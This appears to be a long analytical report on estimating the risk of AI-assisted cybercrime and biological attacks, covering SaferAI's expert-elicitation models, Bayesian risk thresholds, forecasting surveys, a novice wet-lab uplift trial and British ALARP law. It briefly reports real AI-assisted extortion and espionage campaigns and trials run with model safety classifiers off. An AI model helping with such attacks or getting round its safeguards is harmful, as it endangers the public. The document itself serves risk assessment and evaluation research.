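To estimate total yearly damage, the researchers fit a curve to each expert's range for each factor. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's curves and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution of yearly damage that reflects the experts' uncertainty.

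For quantities, the average of the curve is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

where m is the best guess and a and b are the ends of the range. Suppose an expert's best guess is 200 attackers, with a range of 100 to 900. The average is 300, because the long upper end pulls it up. If the range is 150 to 250, the average is 200, even though the best guess is the same. This turns out to matter for the results.

### What the models found

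In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. The damage rose most for phishing by amateurs. When the researchers assumed an AI model that could solve even the hardest benchmark tasks they had used, the estimated risk rose further and the distributions widened. No single factor contributed most in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. There was no clear sign that AI would help either amateurs or professionals more.

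The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large firms, where the models showed AI making attacks less damaging. The simulated experts wrote that current tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline estimates often had long upper ends, but the simulated experts tended to give narrow, even ranges. This difference can lower the average by a third even if the best guess stays the same, as in the example above. When several factors shrink this way, the total falls sharply. An elite spy can stop using an unhelpful AI tool, so most of the decline in estimated damage is probably an artefact.

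The researchers recommend against using the exact figures for decisions. They think comparisons are more useful, for example for deciding which defences to strengthen first. That is sensible in general, but the same statistical problem affects the comparisons too. It lowered individual factors in several other scenarios, including data theft and website flooding, where increases in other factors hid the effect. If a security manager ranked the nine scenarios by uplift, the order would partly reflect how badly the simulated experts had copied the shape of the baseline.

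The phishing result has a different weakness. Neither benchmark tests how well a model writes a deceptive email, so the large uplift must come mostly from what Claude already believed about AI and phishing rather than from the benchmark scores. Those beliefs may well be right.

### Factors that move together

In the simulation, the number of attackers doesn't depend on how much an attack earns, although in reality a more profitable crime attracts more criminals. Suppose each of the four factors in the invented example with $10 million of damage is equally likely to be half its expected value or one and a half times it. If the factors vary independently, the expected damage is still $10 million. If they all rise and fall together, the damage is either $0.6 million or $51 million, and the average is about $26 million.

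The simulation captures part of this. Each run takes all its values from one expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces some very high totals. The chance of passing each step also depends on having passed the one before, and on the AI model's ability. SaferAI's researchers point out that they could link the remaining factors mathematically, but they would then have to ask experts how strongly each pair is linked. Bad estimates might do more harm than leaving the links out. That is a fair concern with a busy panel, but independence still isn't a safe assumption. If higher profits attract more attackers, the models underestimate how bad the worst years would be.

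The models also hold defences constant, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. This matters more for some attacks than others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in targeted emails written by an AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails without a single false alarm. Such a filter would let through about 28 of 1,000 AI-written emails, which would produce about 15 clicks at the same click rate, while 1,000 ordinary phishing emails would produce 120 clicks with no filter. The comparison is rough, since attackers would rewrite their emails to get past the filter, but it shows that a defence left out of the model can have a larger effect than the uplift included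 in it.

Other omissions make the estimate too high or too low, and their combined effect is hard to work out. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, so effective safeguards would reduce the damage. They also leave out wholly new kinds of attack, which would increase it. Because each scenario is fixed, the models don't represent how attackers choose their targets, a question that terrorism modellers at least debated.

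### Asking for the total instead

A more basic criticism is that the multiplication may not be worth doing. The analyst could instead describe the AI model to the experts and ask how much damage it will cause in a year. They could then allow for new defences, police action, changes in profit and anything else they consider important, whereas under SaferAI's method they can only answer the organisers' questions. Critics add that if experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts combine. SaferAI's risk model does not show this disagreement because the organisers chose its structure.

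SaferAI's researchers reply that narrow questions are easier to answer. Experts often interpret even a narrow question differently, so in answering a broad one they might be imagining quite different attacks. The teams in the ASSURANCE exercise likewise interpreted the word "rupture" differently. The researchers also cite older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved people's estimates, though they concede that these may not apply to AI. A defender also couldn't tell from a total alone which step to work on.

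Murray and colleagues acknowledge much of the critics' argument in the methodology paper. People can estimate whether a state's hackers will get into a network from a general sense of how often they do. Once the analyst splits the question into specific methods, the model will miss some of the ways in, and the experts may each picture a different route. Their combined answers may then describe an attack that none of them had in mind. So when records show how often a step succeeds but not how, the researchers don't split that step further.

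Neither side has tested its claim on AI-assisted crime. The obvious experiment is to ask the same experts to estimate both the parts and the total, which SaferAI would like to do when it can afford the experts' time. A large gap between the two answers would show that the model lacked something the experts cared about, but not which answer was right. The critics probably have the better argument for now about estimating overall damage, because the model omits the responses of attackers and defenders, which could outweigh everything it includes, though a total on its own is not much use for choosing between defences.

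### The reactor study of 1975

SaferAI compares its work with WASH-1400, the first systematic calculation of the probability of nuclear reactor accidents, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Regulators had relied on the argument that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could break through these barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were very unlikely, which required estimating their probability.

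The study attracted fierce criticism, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But WASH-1400 had found that much of the danger came from seemingly minor faults, while regulators had concentrated on dramatic failures such as a large broken pipe. The accident at Three Mile Island, later in 1979, began with such minor faults. The commission later adopted numerical goals, including a limit of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years, and probabilistic analysis became a normal part of nuclear regulation.

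This history supports the idea that a ranking can be useful while the absolute numbers are still in dispute, and it also supports publishing those numbers. Outsiders can find the mismatched task number and the missing defences in SaferAI's work only because SaferAI wrote down its assumptions, whereas a developer's statement that a model gives "no meaningful uplift" leaves them little to check.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to how the estimates improved. Reactor analysts had plans of the plant, and engineers could count pump and valve failures. Each year of operation added to the record, and a regulator could order companies to keep it. SaferAI's rankings depend mostly on estimates from one AI model. The attackers it studies also have strong reasons to hide their failures and, unlike pumps and valves, to change their methods in response to defenses.

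The US government's 2006 bioterrorism assessment resembles SaferAI's models more closely than a reactor study does, because it also required experts to estimate what people would do. Its reviewers considered it unfit for decisions. SaferAI's models are easier to test because cybercrime is common. Researchers could compare a forecast of ransomware damage with actual losses, even though the records are incomplete, and nobody can do that for anthrax. SaferAI has not yet made such a comparison.

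### Berkeley's proposal for risk thresholds

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, want to use similar models to decide when the risk from an AI model becomes intolerable. They reviewed AI companies' published cyber thresholds and found almost no probabilities in them. Most use words such as "meaningful" or "significant", often with no stated baseline. One exception is the threshold from the company Magic, which refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks.

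They propose using Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node is an uncertain quantity, such as the quality of phishing emails, and arrows show which quantities influence which others. Each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. When there is new evidence about one node, the computer updates the rest.

Here is a small invented example. An analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that criminals can use AI to write phishing emails as well as an expert can. If they can, the chance of very high losses next year is 30%, and otherwise it is 5%. The overall chance is

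0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 10%

Then a survey finds that click rates have doubled. The analyst thinks a survey would find this 80% of the time if criminals had the ability, and 20% of the time if they did not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they have it rises to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%

and, if the click rate matters only as a sign of that ability, the chance of very high losses rises to 17.5%. If the regulator's limit was 15%, the survey has taken the risk past it.

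SaferAI's models are already Bayesian networks in which a user can set the benchmark score and read off the damage, but they don't contain enough information to answer arbitrary questions, such as how likely one step is to have succeeded given that another failed. Jackson and colleagues want networks that can also work backwards from an outcome to its probable causes, take in incident reports and the results of red-teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave), and include the defenders. Their phishing case study has nodes for how fast defenders adapt and how many emails they detect. Adding defenders in this way would fill one of the largest gaps in SaferAI's approach.

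A more complex network requires many more estimates. If a node depends on four others, each with three possible states, the analyst needs a separate set of probabilities for each of the 81 combinations. SaferAI's experts already had to answer 50 questions for a much simpler network.

SaferAI used Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation together, with expert opinion as input to both. Jackson and colleagues prefer networks partly because, in their view, simulation typically needs historical data, while networks can work with scarce data. SaferAI's models show that this contrast is too sharp. A network can combine scarce data with expert judgement consistently, but it can't make that judgement better informed.

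They are more persuasive on testing. One check they suggest is whether a network, given only what people knew beforehand, would have predicted the AI-assisted attacks of 2025. In one attack, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in about a month. In another, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. This test would be hard to run fairly now that every expert knows about both cases, but analysts could record their predictions for the following year and check those.

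Even a well-tested network would not show where the limit should be. Jackson and colleagues describe that as a question for society, and note that most of the people who bear the risk of AI-assisted crime do not control it.

### After the benchmarks

When SaferAI ran its simulations in October 2025, the best recorded scores were about 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. In 2026 the strongest AI models saturated both benchmarks, meaning they got nearly everything right, so the scores can no longer be used to distinguish between them.

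SaferAI had partly prepared for this by asking its experts about a model that could solve even the hardest tasks, so that the table would still work for future models. A user can therefore still look up an answer, but it now always comes from the last row of the table. That row is the least reliable, because the human experts disagreed most about quantities there and were describing abilities that nobody had yet seen.

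The table also ends at the hardest BountyBench task, so an AI model that can barely complete that task gets the same risk estimate as one that can break into a well-defended company network unaided. Extending the curve beyond that task would be guesswork, because the benchmarks don't measure differences in capability above that level.

The researchers' own rule requires unsaturated benchmarks, so they now need new tests and a new round of questions. HSE's failure rate for pressure vessels lasted for decades, but SaferAI's benchmarks lasted about a year, and its human panel took eight weeks to estimate one of the nine scenarios. Simulated experts are therefore appealing, even with their present faults.

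Harder tests could improve the method as well as extend it. In a cyber range, which is a simulated company network, an AI model has to get in, gain administrator rights and move between machines in a single attempt. This matches the steps in SaferAI's risk models much more closely than separate puzzles do, so the experts would have to guess less about those steps. Cyber ranges can't measure how many criminals will attempt attacks or how much their victims will pay. SaferAI is working on adding cyber ranges, along with incident reports and records of how AI models behave during tests.

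Saturation makes part of the forecast testable, because that part was conditional on AI that could solve the hardest tasks, and such AI now exists. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If no rise appears, analysts know they have to look for the mistake. They could start by comparing the forecast for ransomware against small firms with the losses for 2026 and 2027. If losses fall short, the experts may have overestimated AI, but it is also possible that safeguards kept the best AI away from criminals, that gangs were slow to adopt it, or that defenders used it first. To tell these explanations apart, analysts would need to record how many attackers had access and how defences had changed, and SaferAI's models currently include neither.

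## Forecasts and laboratory trials of AI-assisted biological risk

Researchers who study biological risk have gone further than SaferAI in checking forecasts against outcomes. They have asked specialists to estimate how likely an AI-assisted epidemic is, and to predict test scores and laboratory results that became known within months. These results provide a rare check on both expert judgement and capability evaluations.

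### The yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic

The largest survey on the subject comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the participants: 46 experts in biology or biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Each estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the estimate for various assumptions about what AI could do. These are some of the experts' median answers:

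| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and on orders of genetic material | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing a model's refusals, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts thought the two together would remove most of the added risk.

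In the middle rows, the median expert gave a slightly lower risk to a world in which half of all non-experts can make influenza than to one in which AI does well on a written test, although the first sounds much more dangerous. The difference may be noise, or the experts may have taken the test score as a sign of much broader abilities. Either way, the figures are too rough to rank AI capabilities by risk.

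The written test was the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about fixing problems in virology experiments. According to the abstract of the same study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, checked in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had already matched it. Scores have kept rising. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) finds that OpenAI's latest model answers about 61% of the questions correctly, compared with 21.6% for experts.

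### Four surprises about AI progress

The same institute had seen this error before. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters predicted both near-term events and dangers to humanity over the rest of the century. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

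| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI every time, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The four results probably share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated mistakes would be.

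Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress on hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so they don't underestimate technology in general. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat two trivial rules, "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue". Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, which favors the first rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

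### Novices in a laboratory

A benchmark score matters for biological risk only if someone can use the model to do something in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether people could do so in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

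The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. All participants received safety training and a four-hour lesson on using AI, then worked alone for eight weeks in 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each one came from.

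Three of the five tasks together stand in for the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers had announced in advance that success at these three would be the main outcome.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

On the main outcome, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer participants succeeded. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

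The trial is more informative about the absolute difference. By a standard approximation, nine successes among 153 people give a 95% interval for AI's effect of roughly −10 to +7 percentage points. So although the trial is small and leaves the ratio very uncertain, it can rule out the possibility that these models turned a large share of novices into competent laboratory workers.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The step results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes a late step must also have completed the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how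 few people had finished, so it should count for less than the main result.

Earlier laboratory trials were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one by Anthropic with 8 participants, which found no evidence of uplift, and another with 10, which had results that favored AI but was too small to be conclusive. The AI company Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for its more capable models, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It tested Beam itself in a small trial in which novices only wrote plans. Participants got less help from Beam than from Kimi K3, a competing model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

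### What forecasters had expected

While the Active Site trial was still running or its results were unknown, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the median predictions with the outcome:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
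| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters' estimate for the internet group was reasonable, since five successes out of 76 are consistent with a true success rate of about 2% to 15%. The corresponding range for the AI group is about 1% to 13%, so the median forecast of 27% was clearly too high, and most of the forecasters' error came from overestimating this group's success rate.

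Forecasters made the opposite mistake about benchmarks, where AI kept beating their expectations. A regulator can't correct both errors by moving every expert estimate in the same direction. The direction of the error seems to depend on whether experts are forecasting a model's performance on tests of knowledge or what people manage to do with the model.

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, even though they knew the work best. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. But with only 17 virologists, the differences between groups are uncertain, and Parry and colleagues are careful not to conclude that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject.

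### Why high scores did not become laboratory skill

A second experiment shows the gap between benchmarks and laboratory work more clearly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based tasks, with AI models from about the same period as those in the laboratory trial. Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of eight biology benchmarks, and better than experts on three of the four with expert scores. They were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group. In the laboratory trial, the corresponding ratio for completing the core tasks was 0.79.

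These ratios measure different things, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against comparing uplift from written tests with uplift from laboratory work. But a developer who has only the benchmark result has to make some such comparison to assess risk. In 2025, a fourfold gain on the test did not mean a large gain in the laboratory.

One explanation is that novices don't get the best answers a model can give. In the computer-based experiment, the models often scored higher alone than when a novice used them. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used AI more did no better at the cell culture task, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped.

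Another explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing or watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, describe how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task. Before any practical work, participants had to choose materials and a method on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people passed this stage, but many of them had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. The reviewers found that only 29 had made choices that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 finished the task.

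So the success rate in the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. That would mean poor advice held participants back more than it had seemed to, and lack of manual skill less. This matters for forecasting because developers can fix poor advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, and the researchers expect future trials could find more uplift. That is plausible, but they tested only the new models' advice, and nobody has yet shown that beginners who receive it do better in the laboratory.

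Developers are also trying to make benchmarks more realistic. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks with raw experimental data, on the grounds that tests built from published figures may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. This could narrow the gap, though a benchmark that tests a model alone still doesn't measure how a beginner would perform with its help.

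Trials are expensive and slow. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the Active Site trial's researchers puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. The researcher suggests running trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean, and using benchmarks alone for the models in between. This schedule works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which is impossible once outsiders have their own copies.

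### From a trial result to a yearly risk

Suppose a future trial did find a large effect. A regulator would still need to know how much more likely an epidemic had become. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, works this out for one scenario, in which an individual or very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. The calculation resembles SaferAI's:

yearly chance = people × share able to make the virus × share not stopped × share who try each year × chance that it spreads

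Righetti then multiplies by the deaths such an epidemic would cause. The hypothetical trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts separately finds that AI can help to write a satisfactory plan of attack. Righetti does the sum for three groups of people:

| Group | Share able to make the virus | Would try, per million a year | Growth in the group's risk |
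| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biologists with laboratory doctorates | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 2 times |
| Science graduates | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 22 times |
| Other people | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 20 times |

The total risk rises about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, because the biologists account for a large part of the original risk and the risk from them only doubles. This adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

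A trial can supply only the second column. The third column is a judgement about how many people want to start an epidemic, and any error in it carries through to the result. Righetti's 90% range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% a year, which is the central estimate without AI, to about 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which is close to Righetti's. Because they were responding to Righetti's analysis, their agreement is less reassuring than if they had made independent estimates.

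An effect of 10 percentage points lies outside the Active Site trial's approximate interval. The trial's tasks were also easier than making influenza, because participants had the equipment and materials at hand and did each part separately. The AI models of mid-2025 therefore almost certainly fell short of Righetti's threshold for novices. It is unknown whether the models of late 2026 also fall short.

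### Weighting experts by their record

SaferAI's two-round protocol treats all experts as equally good at estimating. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft, tests how well each expert estimates. Along with the questions of interest, each expert answers calibration questions from the same field, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will. For example, an expert on gas clouds might estimate concentrations that instruments had measured in a field trial.

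For every question the expert gives three numbers: a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to be above or below, and a value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should see the truth fall below the range about once, in the lower half nine times, in the upper half nine times and above the range once. Here are two invented experts:

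| Where the truth fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below the range | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| In the lower half | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| In the upper half | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Above the range | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Expert B is overconfident, with seven answers outside a range that should miss only two. To measure this, the analyst computes

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of answers that fell in each row and pᵢ is the expected share. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. From the chi-squared distribution, it is about 0.83 for A and 0.03 for B.

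An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the method also uses an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores. If B's narrower ranges result in twice A's information score, A still gets about 94% of the weight. The analyst can also set a minimum calibration score and ignore every expert below it.

The evidence for this method is fairly good. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 professional studies. They set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions in each study and tested the combined forecast on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33, on a measure that combines calibration with narrowness of ranges. Testing on separate questions answers an earlier objection by the decision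 analyst Robert Clemen, that a method looks better than it is when the same questions are used to set the weights and judge the result. But most of the gain came from narrower ranges, and on the unseen questions the weighted forecasts were somewhat less well calibrated than the simple average.

### Calibration questions for a catastrophe

To weight experts on AI catastrophe, an analyst would need to test them on questions that have answers that can be checked and that call for the same kind of judgement. Many questions meet the first requirement. Experts could predict the success rate in the next laboratory trial, a benchmark score six months ahead, or the number of ransomware payments next year. It is much less clear that experts who predict these well would also be good at judging how many people would start an epidemic.

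Parry and colleagues came closest to trying this. They scored their 77 forecasters on 12 questions about the Active Site trial and looked separately at the best fifth, which comprised ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This is a cruder version of Cooke's weighting. Before learning the results, the best forecasters gave a median chance of 0.18% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. Selecting the best forecasters therefore changed the median by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the spread among forecasters. The middle half of all forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

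The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found that accuracy on the 38 short-run questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with participants' views on the dangers of the coming century. Accurate forecasters may disagree about these dangers as much as everyone else does, or the short-run questions may not test the skill needed to judge long-run risks.

The choice of calibration questions could also decide the result, and neither AI benchmarks nor laboratory results are obviously the right choice. Domain experts predicted AI benchmarks better than superforecasters did, while superforecasters did better on the laboratory trial. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median domain expert in the tournament put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. An analyst who tested forecasters on benchmarks would therefore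 tend to favour the group with the higher estimate, and one who tested them on laboratory results would tend to favour the group with the lower.

Waiting to see what happens doesn't help either, because a few years without an epidemic are weak evidence about rare events. It would take more than 130 such years to favour an estimate of 0.3% a year over one of 1.5% by five to one.

### What the forecasts are still good for

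Despite this record, elicitation has advantages over leaving the estimates unstated. A committee that declares a risk "low" may include one member who means 1% and another who means 0.005%. Once they write down numbers, they can look for why they differ. In biology, one reason was disagreement about how many beginners could do the work without AI. The Active Site trial has largely settled that question for the tasks it covered. Righetti publishes the model as a web page where readers can change the assumptions, so anyone who disputes the result can find the assumption responsible. Officials who used the US government's 2006 bioterrorism assessment could not do that, because they saw only relative scores.

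Forecasters can also revise written forecasts in light of new evidence. After learning the results of the trial, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the chance of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. Some of this convergence may be conformity, because the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results.

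People don't always update as they said they would. In the institute's first survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a test, which it had done by April 2025. When Parry and colleagues later surveyed their own forecasters, the median was still 0.3%. The two groups differed, and the second survey defined an outbreak slightly more broadly, which should if anything have raised the figure. Some respondents may not have known about the test. It also seems likely that when AI passes a test years earlier than expected, people conclude that the test was a poor sign of danger. A regulator who wanted to tighten the rules automatically once a model reached a certain score would have to decide beforehand whether to resist that conclusion.

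Parry and colleagues recorded what their forecasters would conclude from different results in the next trial. If 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group, the median forecaster would put the yearly chance of an outbreak at about 0.7%. If half the AI group succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Most expect a much lower success rate, with a median forecast of 7% for a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. The models' advice has improved so much since the first trial that these forecasts may well be too low, and a single repeat would be enough to find out.

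## Reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable without a risk figure

A company in Britain can usually meet its main legal duty on safety without calculating how likely an accident is. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires companies to protect people from the risks of their work "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard risk specialists call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains that the act sets out what companies must achieve and lets them choose how, so it covers a new technology before anyone has written rules for it. HSE already applies the duty to AI that affects health and safety at work.

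The usual definition of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner may omit a precaution only by proving that this burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* concludes that a company must adopt every measure except those with grossly disproportionate costs. The company may therefore have to pay for a measure whose cost exceeds its benefit.

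The safety magazine SHP, in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, points out that Edwards was a personal injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the act HSE now enforces. But the House of Lords later reasoned similarly about the act itself. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories*, Lord Jauncey said that a court must weigh the likelihood of the risk against the means, including cost, of eliminating it. A company therefore needs some view of how likely an accident is, though not necessarily a number.

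### The price of a safeguard

A company that wants to refuse an expensive measure can express both the measure's cost and the reduction in risk in money. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives the cost of a fatal injury at work as £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of that is for the loss of life itself, and the rest covers costs such as lost output.

Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of an accident that kills ten people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year, at a plant with 20 years left to run. The deaths it averts are

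10 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) × 20 = 0.018

which is worth about £41,000. The company still can't refuse a safeguard that costs £50,000, because the cost has to be grossly disproportionate. HSE has no formula for "grossly". Its rules of thumb start from factors it proposed at a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: costs of up to 3 times the benefit for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public and 10 times for high ones. With a factor of 10, the company should be ready to spend about £408,000.

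Now suppose the frequency is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, from about 32 times lower than the estimate to 32 times higher. (The teams in the ASSURANCE exercise did worse than this for a single pipe.) The safeguard still removes nine-tenths of the risk, but its value changes enormously:

| Accident frequency without the safeguard | Deaths averted in 20 years | Value | Limit with a factor of 10 |
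| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 316,000 a year | 0.0006 | £1,300 | £13,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.018 | £41,000 | £408,000 |
| 1 in 316 a year | 0.57 | £1.3 million | £12.9 million |

Other disputes about the calculation look minor by comparison. Discounting future benefits at HSE's rate of 1.5% a year would lower each value by about 14%. Thomas (2019) argues that Britain's official value for preventing a death has lost credibility and proposes the J-value, which divides the cost of a measure by the most it would be reasonable to spend. The J-value may be a better way to value lives, but the analyst still has to know how often the accident would happen.

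UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry copy of draft HSE advice, has a rule for uncertain inputs. If an input could be wrong by a factor of three, a company that used its central estimate can reject a measure only if it costs more than three times the limit. In the example above, the company would have to show that the safeguard cost more than £12.9 million. By the same rule, an AI developer that described its risks as impossible to estimate would have to accept more safeguards than one with good data.

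Even HSE's illustrations depend on a frequency. HSE says that spending £1 million to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is obviously proportionate, which seems obvious only because readers assume that the explosion is reasonably likely. If the explosion has a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening each year and the plant will run for 25 years, the benefit of preventing it is about £85,000. Even if the company had to spend up to 10 times the benefit, the limit would be about £850,000, so it could arguably refuse to spend £1 million.

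The sum has further problems when the hazard is an AI model. Under UKOPA's checklist, a company can count its own costs but not other people's. If a filter stops a vaccine researcher from getting an answer, most of the loss falls on the researcher, and the developer could count only the lost business. When a shutdown delays oil production, the operator can still sell the oil later, so the checklist allows it to count little more than interest on the postponed income. A developer that delays a release, however, probably loses those months of income for good, because a rival's model may soon overtake its own.

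*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) proposes a broader calculation for neural networks and other complex models in safety-critical work. It defines model risk as the expected harm from wrong or misused outputs, and includes downstream benefits so that engineers can compare alternatives. This would suit a model that inspects welds, because engineers know what happens after it misses a crack, but they could not list the consequences of every answer from a general-purpose chatbot.

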